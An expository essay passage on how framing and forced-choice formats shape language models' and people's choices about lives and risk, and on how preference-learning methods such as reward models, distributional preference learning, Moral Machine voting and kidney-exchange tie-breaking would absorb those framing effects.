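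The models' answers changed with the wording in 32.4 percent of cases. Nearly all of these changes (98.1 percent) were to or from "uncertain", and answers switched between yes and no in only 0.63 percent of all cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the description gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure.

| Model | Cases in which the advice changed |
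|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues found insensitive to framing, but here its advice changed in a third of cases. Models that can calculate an average payoff seem to be less affected by wording when that calculation answers the question than when the question calls for a judgment.

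The negative wording made the models more cautious when they decided whether to accept a risk for one patient, but it made them gamble more in the outbreak. People show the same pattern. Negative wording makes them more cautious in the lung-cancer study, which also asked about a risk for one patient, and more willing to gamble in the disease problem.

In a follow-up with three models, Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed wording with conversational questions and repeated each one. Answers still differed much more between the two frames than between repeats of the same question. Putting the probabilities into one standard form cut the changes in advice from 34.2 to 6.7 percent. A standard form is easier to find for a single chance of success than for an outbreak, where Kahneman and Tversky saw no obvious one.

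### How many lives for one life?

Researchers can also look for the values behind a model's choices by asking it thousands of paired questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two states of the world at a time and asked which the model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked in both orders and then gave each state a value, so that the difference between two values predicted how often the model would pick one over the other. To compare lives, they included different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

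U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants for that country. The curve often fitted very well. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones.

The exchange rate is so extreme partly because the curve is logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same value, so going from 1,000 lives to 10,000 is worth no more than going from 1 to 10. Offsetting a modest preference for one side therefore takes many more lives on the other.

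The same curve would make a model extremely cautious about risk. The average of ln(100) and ln(400) is ln(200), so the model would be indifferent between saving 200 people for certain and the earlier coin flip that saves 100 or 400, even though the flip saves 250 people on average. It would refuse any gamble that might save nobody, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

It is doubtful that models apply such a curve to risky rescues. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lotteries values closer to the probability-weighted average of the values of their outcomes, as an expected utility maximiser would. However, the example lottery they print is a coin flip for $100 rather than a rescue. GPT-4o's choices in the outbreak count against a single curve over survivors. Such a curve would make it take the sure option in both frames, but it did so 99 percent of the time in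 one and 66 percent in the other.

### Do forced answers reveal preferences?

A model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot express indifference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the same countries with and without a neutral answer, and found that the ranking of countries came from forcing a choice. It concludes that models form many of their answers in response to how the question is asked. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so on 48 to 100 percent of the questions about their stated preferences, depending on the model. Similarly, many of Yeo's human participants called both rescues permissible once they had that option.

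Models that are forced to choose can still give orderly answers when asked repeatedly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers fitted values to some of the choices made by seven newer models, and those values predicted 94.4 percent of the held-out choices. The paper argues that such values do not reliably carry over into what the models do.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied a harder test: a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements, ordered from worse to better, and compared each statement with 30 others. On average across 16 model versions, only 59.5 percent of the sets showed no dip in preference as the statements improved. The test is strict, because a single small dip counts as a failure, and preference did rise overall in most sets.

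Models did best on statements about life and species. They passed 68 percent of the time when answering directly and 89 percent when reasoning first. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every time when it reasoned first. Models' preferences about lives may therefore be more orderly than their other preferences. But Ajayi and colleagues left out statements that they could improve only by raising a quantity, so their results do not show whether models consistently prefer saving more people.

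The order of the answers also affects which one a model picks. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three models picked the first-listed answer to opinion questions 77 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. Chandramouli and Gernand shuffled the options in every run, and Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, so a bias towards the first answer would not favour any one option. With either method, a model that always picked the first answer would appear indifferent between the options.

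### Do models choose equal chances?

Tests of medical allocation come closest to Taurek's question about the scarce drug. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney and compared their answers with those of people, who often hesitate or change their minds. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) extends the comparison by examining whether models show the same disagreement and indecision as people or follow different rules. Because a kidney goes to one patient, these dilemmas do not involve choosing between saving one person and saving five.

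According to *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models prioritize an equal distribution of resources over the benefit to patients. Most of Ubel's jurors similarly chose the cheap screening test for everybody, although it would save fewer lives. But equal shares are not the same as equal chances, since a model that divides a drug equally between David and the five others would give David too little to survive.

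A model's randomness can also act as a lottery that nobody intended. Suppose a model must choose between saving David and saving the five, and picks the five in 83 percent of conversations. If many hospitals used the model, patients would face almost the same odds as under the weighted lottery. From the answers alone, a researcher could not tell whether the model was following that rule or was inconsistent. Developers can turn the randomness down, and the same model would then save the five every time.

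### A famous problem and its paraphrases

The only scenario about lives in Chandramouli and Gernand's study is the disease problem, which is also the study's most famous scenario. Models' training text probably includes many accounts of it, along with the percentages from 1981, so a model could reproduce the textbook pattern without weighing the options. It could also recognise the problem as a test of consistency and give the same answer to both versions. The large effects in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o fit the first possibility, but the explicit mention of deaths could equally have caused them.

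The two versions of the outbreak may also not be equivalent. Both begin with an outbreak "expected to affect 600 people", which does not necessarily mean that all 600 will die without help. A model could read "200 people are saved" as leaving the other 400 ill but alive, but it could not read "400 people will die" that way.

Payne's invented stories show that framing can affect a model's answer to a problem it hasn't seen before, and Ge and colleagues altered their gambles to make memorised answers less likely. Neither study asked about an outbreak. A better test of whether models are recalling the outbreak problem would be a new story about lives, with new numbers. For example, a ferry with 240 passengers is sinking, and one plan saves 60 of them while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. If framing had as large an effect on this problem as on the outbreak problem, memory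 of the textbook version would be a poor explanation.

Small changes in wording also matter. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, with the same numbers and the same frame. Without cards, the framing effect varied across the three wordings by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. With cards, GPT-4o-mini's still varied by 35 to 48 points. Each wording had only 60 runs per frame, so differences of a few points mean little, but with a gap of 50 points, results from a single vignette can badly misrepresent a model.

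### Which models have faced choices about lives?

The studies cover many models, but few of them combine lives with risk.

| Study | Models tested include | What the questions were about |
|---|---|---|
| Chandramouli and Gernand | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick | 600 lives, sure option or gamble, in both frames |
| Mazeika and colleagues | GPT-4o | Lives in different countries |
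| Ajayi and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Many values, including life and species |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | Advice to one person, including on treatment |
| Ge and colleagues | GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Money |
| Payne | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sport, careers, mergers, international crises |

Only the six models in the first study chose between a sure option and a gamble for a stated number of people in both frames. None of them reasoned before answering, and none came from Anthropic. Chandramouli and Gernand used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write their paraphrases but did not test it on the problems. The largest framing effects over lives come partly from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 2024 models that newer ones have since replaced. These studies did not test whether newer models that reason first would treat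 200 survivors and 400 deaths as the same outcome.

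## What should an AI system learn from these judgments?

Developers train language models on human judgments as well as text. They usually show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model towards the answers people chose. One such request could be about which rescue plan to adopt. If raters favor a plan when it is described as one that "saves 200 people" but not when it is described as one that lets "400 people die", the developers have to decide what the system should learn from their answers.

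### Turning choices into scores

Developers usually fit a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the ones people like better get higher scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this kind of training, gives the standard rule that connects scores to choices. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

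where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores imply an even split, a gap of 1 implies that 73 percent choose A, and a gap of 2 implies 88 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices as likely as possible. With only two options, the best gap is the natural logarithm of the odds.

In the 1981 gain frame, 72 percent of students chose the sure option, which gives it a score advantage of ln(72/28), or +0.94. In the loss frame, 22 percent did, and the advantage is ln(22/78), or −1.27.

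What the system learns depends on whether the reward model scores the full text or only the outcomes. If it scores the full text, it can learn a separate reward gap between the sure option and the gamble for each wording, and a system trained on it will switch as the students did. If it scores only the outcomes (200 alive and 400 dead, against a one-in-three chance that everyone lives), it has to use one gap for both groups. With equal numbers of gain and loss questions, 47 percent of the raters choose the sure option and the gap is −0.12, which is close to indifference, though neither group was indifferent. If 80 percent of the questions use the gain frame, 62 percent choose the sure option and the gap is +0.49. The sign changes when about 56 percent of the questions use the gain frame, so the mix of wordings determines the attitude to risk that the system learns.

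The table repeats the calculation for two other results.

| Data | Gain frame only | 80% gain frame | Even mix | Loss frame only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1981 | +0.94 | +0.49 | −0.12 | −1.27 |
| Meta-analysis of 1999 | +0.53 | +0.35 | +0.08 | −0.36 |
| Gaines, 2020 | +0.28 | +0.24 | +0.18 | +0.08 |

A system that learned from the answers of Gaines's respondents would favour the sure option whatever the mix. With the more typical figures from the meta-analysis, the mix would still determine whether the system favoured the sure option or the gamble.

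Training can turn a small preference among raters into a much stronger one in the model. In the textbook's account, developers train the language model to maximise its score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour. If the training fully succeeds, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' scores and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts out choosing each programme half the time. With β = 1, it ends up choosing the sure option as often as the raters did. With β = 0.1, it chooses the sure option only 23 percent of the time after training on the even mix of gain and loss frames, in which 47 percent of raters chose it. After training on the mix with 80 percent gain frames, it chooses the sure option more than 99 percent of the time.

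### Every set of values fits the choices

A developer who wants to train the system on what the raters value cannot learn this from their choices alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which records what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into choices and includes all her biases. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the choices an observer sees.

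Take a student who would choose the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame. At least four descriptions fit her:

- She values every life equally, and the wording distorts her choices.
- She makes no mistakes, and what she wants is to pick the sure option when it is called a rescue and the gamble when the sure option is called a loss.
- She wants nothing, and chooses out of habit.
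- She wants as few survivors as possible, and gets every decision backwards.

More observations would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The second and third descriptions are about as short as any description can be, since they add almost nothing to a record of the choices. The fourth adds little more than a minus sign to the first. A realistic account of a person's biases is long, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. The claim that realistic accounts are long rests on examples, not a proof, and the whole result assumes a "reasonable" programming language, a term that nobody has defined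 precisely.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observation can supply them. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them. For example, hardly anyone would take the fourth description of the student seriously. Ruling out the second requires the principle that how a choice is described should not affect it, and people dispute whether breaking that principle is always an error. Even with the principle, a developer doesn't know whether the student would be cautious or bold without the distortion.

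### Modelling the bias

One response is to model the bias and estimate it together with the values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for people who give in to temptation. In their example, someone walks through a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut store. On two of three trips she eats donuts, and on the third she reaches the café by a long detour that avoids passing a donut store. A method that assumes she chooses what she values most, apart from random noise, infers that she prefers donuts.

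Evans and colleagues allowed that she might overvalue whatever is close at hand, whether or not she foresees this. They started from a range of possible people with different values, beliefs, noise and strength of temptation, and calculated how likely each was to have made the three trips. The detour makes sense if she wants the café and knows she would give in to the smell of donuts. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and 54 percent of 50 people who saw the same trips thought so too.

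They list framing effects among people's systematic biases but did not model them. The simplest way to model framing in the disease problem is to add a term to the score gap that raises it in the gain frame and lowers it by the same amount in the loss frame. The 1981 figures then give a gap of −0.16 before the term is added, and the mix of gain-frame and loss-frame questions no longer affects that estimate.

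But this works only if the two wordings push equally hard, and other assumptions fit the two percentages just as well.

| Assumption about the wording | Score advantage of the sure option | Share who would choose it undistorted |
|---|---|---|
| Both wordings shift the score equally | −0.16 | 46% |
| Half the people follow the wording, and the rest ignore it | −0.24 | 44% |
| Only "will die" distorts choices | +0.94 | 72% |
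| Only "will be saved" distorts choices | −1.27 | 22% |

Two numbers from a classroom therefore illustrate the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The second row is Goldin and Reck's calculation. The choices of people who read about both the survivors and the deaths support the first two rows in Druckman's experiment but not in Gaines's. Using such a group as a check also requires the normative assumption that the full description reveals what people value.

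A bias model is also open to Thoma's objection, because it can treat a rater's considered caution as a mistake and overrule it.

### Changing the question

Instead of correcting the answers afterwards, developers can collect better ones. The easiest change is to state both outcomes exactly, for example by saying that under the sure option exactly 200 people live and exactly 400 die. This would remove much of the distortion, but it assumes that a complete description is neutral, and DeKay's respondents still differed by 10 points between two complete versions. A system would learn to prefer the sure option from either version, since the respondents' choices would give that option an advantage of +1.10 in one and +0.62 in the other. However, only one of DeKay's four problems was about human lives.

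An AI system that learns from one group's judgments might learn the opposite from another's. Full descriptions gave −0.28 with Druckman's respondents and +0.66 with Gaines's. Exact wording makes answers less sensitive to phrasing, but they can still differ across samples, years and stories.

A system trained only on complete descriptions may still respond to the wording when people later ask it for advice, because they will write either "we can save 200" or "we'll lose 400". Developers would have to rewrite each request into the standard form before the system answers it. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they put probabilities into one form, and the models' advice became far more consistent. Chandramouli and Gernand's results suggest that this may not be enough, since their models often read a card that restated the outcomes and GPT-4o-mini still gave very different answers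 in the two frames.

A more demanding method is to show each rater both versions, point out that they match, and keep the answer she gives after thinking about it. This assumes that her answer after reflection is stable. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt this: people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes, and in 1974, when Slovic and Tversky argued for one answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, some participants changed their minds about what was rational. The rater's final answer may therefore depend on which version or argument she saw last. Developers could randomize the order and check whether the answers still converge.

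Some raters will not settle on one answer, like the puzzled respondents in the 1984 paper who wanted to keep both of their conflicting answers. If everyone whose choice depends on the wording reacted this way, dropping them would leave at most half of the students in the 1981 study. Recording them as indifferent would be more accurate, but it would push every learned attitude towards a 50/50 split.

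### Keeping the disagreement

Each of these methods gives each option a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examined what a single score leaves out. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. If the reward model is given only the outcomes, the frame is also hidden context.

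They proved that standard fitting then ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. This can produce strange results in choices about lives. Suppose the raters are split evenly between the frames, so that 53 percent prefer the gamble to saving 200 people for certain. Now suppose there is a third option, saving 190 people for certain. Everyone prefers saving 200 to saving 190. The raters who prefer saving 200 to the gamble also prefer saving 190 to the gamble, and the rest prefer the gamble to both.

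| Option | Beats the other two with | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Save 200 for certain | 47% (gamble), 100% (190) | 73.5% |
| Gamble on all 600 | 53% (200), 53% (190) | 53% |
| Save 190 for certain | 0% (200), 47% (gamble) | 23.5% |

Adding the third option, which nobody would pick first, moves the sure option from 0.12 behind the gamble to about 0.62 ahead. Raters who know this could also manipulate the result. If everyone who favours the gamble falsely claimed to prefer saving 190 people to saving 200, the gamble would lead again.

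Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that the model learn a spread of scores for each option instead of one number. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which. The spread was wide where the two aims conflicted. They then scored each answer by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that one group of raters would strongly dislike. On a set of prompts written to trick chatbots, the standard model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of prompts, compared with 13 percent for one version of the new method. That version was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

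For the disease problem, one comparison cannot show how widely the scores are spread. In the version of the method that uses bell curves, a 47 percent share fixes only the ratio of the difference in average scores to the width of the spread, at about −0.075. A nearly indifferent population and one split into two groups with strong opposing preferences give the same ratio. Researchers would have to ask many related questions, with different numbers and odds, to detect the two groups.

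Modeling people individually would also require many choices from each person. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate reward model to each user's comparisons with the same logistic rule. The 1981 data can't be used this way because they contain only one choice per student. With a single choice, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap in value between the options grows, so the best-fitting model gives each student an infinitely strong preference for whatever they chose.

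An AI system that preserves the disagreement in these judgments postpones the decision between them. A chatbot can tell the person it advises that people are divided and explain why, but a rescue dispatch system has to choose where to send the boat.

### Voting on crashes and ranking kidney patients

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned public judgments into a decision procedure for a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between two crashes. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. The procedure has four steps:

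1. People compare pairs of crashes, which differ in features such as the number of victims and their ages.
2. The system learns a model of each person's preferences.
3. It combines these into one model of the whole group.
4. When a dilemma arises, it uses the group model to predict how everyone would rank the available outcomes and applies a voting rule.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, with the kinds of preference model they considered, the voting rule hardly matters. Every rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never ranks an option lower for gaining support will accept the option with the highest typical value in the group model. The important moral choices therefore come earlier, in how the system describes a crash and how it combines people's preferences. In their model, the value of a crash depends linearly on its features. If one feature is the number of victims,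 the tenth death counts as much as the first, and the model cannot reproduce psychophysical numbing even if the voters showed it. That may be a good thing, but it reflects a choice by the designers rather than the judgments of the 1.3 million voters.

Noothigattu and colleagues cite an argument that combining many people's views could be better than relying on any one person's, because individual moral mistakes cancel out. This works for random mistakes, but framing pushes people in the same direction, so averaging over a million people who read the same wording would only measure the distortion more precisely. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to basing such decisions on surveys at all, because doing so treats survey data as a substitute for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues intend a vote to decide what a self-driving car should do only as a last resort, when neither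 engineering nor the law settles the question.

The kidney work gives public judgments a smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked the public how to break the ties. First, 100 online workers listed features that ought and ought not to count. Then another 289 people chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The choices covered all 28 pairs of eight patients, who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis, and history of skin cancer.

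Freedman and colleagues fitted scores with the same logistic rule. The young patient who rarely drank and had no other illness was chosen in 94 percent of his comparisons and scored 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission was chosen in 77 percent and scored 0.24. These scores are the exponentials of the ones in the formula above, so the ratio of two scores gives the odds of choosing one patient over the other. Noothigattu and colleagues objected to using them as measures of benefit, because people choosing a young patient over an old one 90 percent of the time doesn't imply that society gains nine times as much from saving the young one. Freedman and colleagues had the same worry and tried a second set of weights that kept the order but made the gaps tiny. In simulations, the results barely changed.

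That robustness depends on using the scores only for ties. The respondents never chose between one patient and two, so Freedman and colleagues thought it wrong to let the scores decide such cases. In their simulations, the algorithm matched about 62 percent of patients whether or not it used the scores. But with the scores, it matched the top-ranked kind of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind, and almost all the difference was among patients whose blood types made them hard to match. Freedman and colleagues presented the system as a demonstration and did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange.

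They always asked respondents who should receive the kidney. Asking who should go without it could produce different scores, for the same reason that the words "saved" and "die" lead to different choices. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) uses data from the same Duke University group to address another weakness, that a single set of scores ignores differences between respondents.

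### When raters want a lottery

Neither system lets the public ask for a coin toss. A view like Taurek's is about the procedure for choosing whom to save, and a score for each outcome cannot express it. If saving David has one score and saving the five has another, a coin toss between them scores the average of the two. That average can never be higher than both scores, no matter how many people consider the toss the fairest choice.

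Letting raters mark two options as equal doesn't solve this. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of this kind of training, asked people to compare pairs of short video clips. It recorded "equally preferable" as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that raters called incomparable. Suppose 60 of 100 raters mark the options as equal because they believe a rescuer must toss a coin between David and the five, and the other 40 choose the five. The five get 70 percent of the votes and a score advantage of 0.85. A system trained hard on that score will save the five nearly every time, though most raters wanted David to have an even chance. Discarding the 60 answers would be worse, because the remaining raters all chose the five.

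The remedy is to offer the coin toss as a separate answer, as the British ventilator survey did. Raters can then prefer it to choosing either patient, and a reward model that scores written answers can rank it first. The system must still make a real random draw, because if it merely varies its answers, nobody has controlled the odds.

The methods also treat numbing and equal chances differently.

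| Method | Valuing lives by proportion | Wanting equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| Model the bias | Removes it only if the designer classes it as a bias | May record people who want equal chances as risk seeking |
| State both outcomes exactly | Leaves it in place, because the size of the group is a fact | Works only if the question states how the survivors are picked |
| Show both versions and keep the reflective answer | Weakens it if people also see the two programmes side by side | Keeps it, because the concern applies in both versions |
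| Keep the disagreement | Separates people who count lives from people who count shares | Preserves a minority view, but someone still has to act |
| Decide the principle first | Settles it by rule | Can require a lottery |

Numbing is the hardest problem for methods that only clarify the wording. The students in the plane experiment read exact percentages and still favoured the small camps. Leaving out the size of the camp would hide the proportion, but it would also remove a fact that someone might reasonably use.

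### Deciding the principle first

The last option is for a body with the authority to do so, such as a health ministry advised by patients and doctors, to first debate and decide how to weigh lives and risk. Developers then build its decision into the system. Freedman and colleagues recommend something similar for a real kidney exchange. Patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff would take part, and experts would explain matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training helps people judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

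This method assumes that deliberation can reach a result that people accept as legitimate. Noothigattu and colleagues turned to voting because even ethicists cannot agree, and the medical ethicists in Ubel's study split almost evenly between the fairer screening test and the one that saved more lives. Principles can also be too vague to program, or conflict when applied to a real case. A one-sided briefing could sway a committee, although its members can ask for the missing figures and have to give their reasons in public.

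The kidney algorithm first maximises transplants, then uses public survey data to break ties. The same arrangement would be risky for choices like the disease problem. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a rule that maximises expected survivors leaves a tie, and survey responses would decide the kind of case where wording seems to matter most. The body that sets the rule would also need to decide how to break ties, for instance by always taking the sure option and drawing lots for the 200 places.
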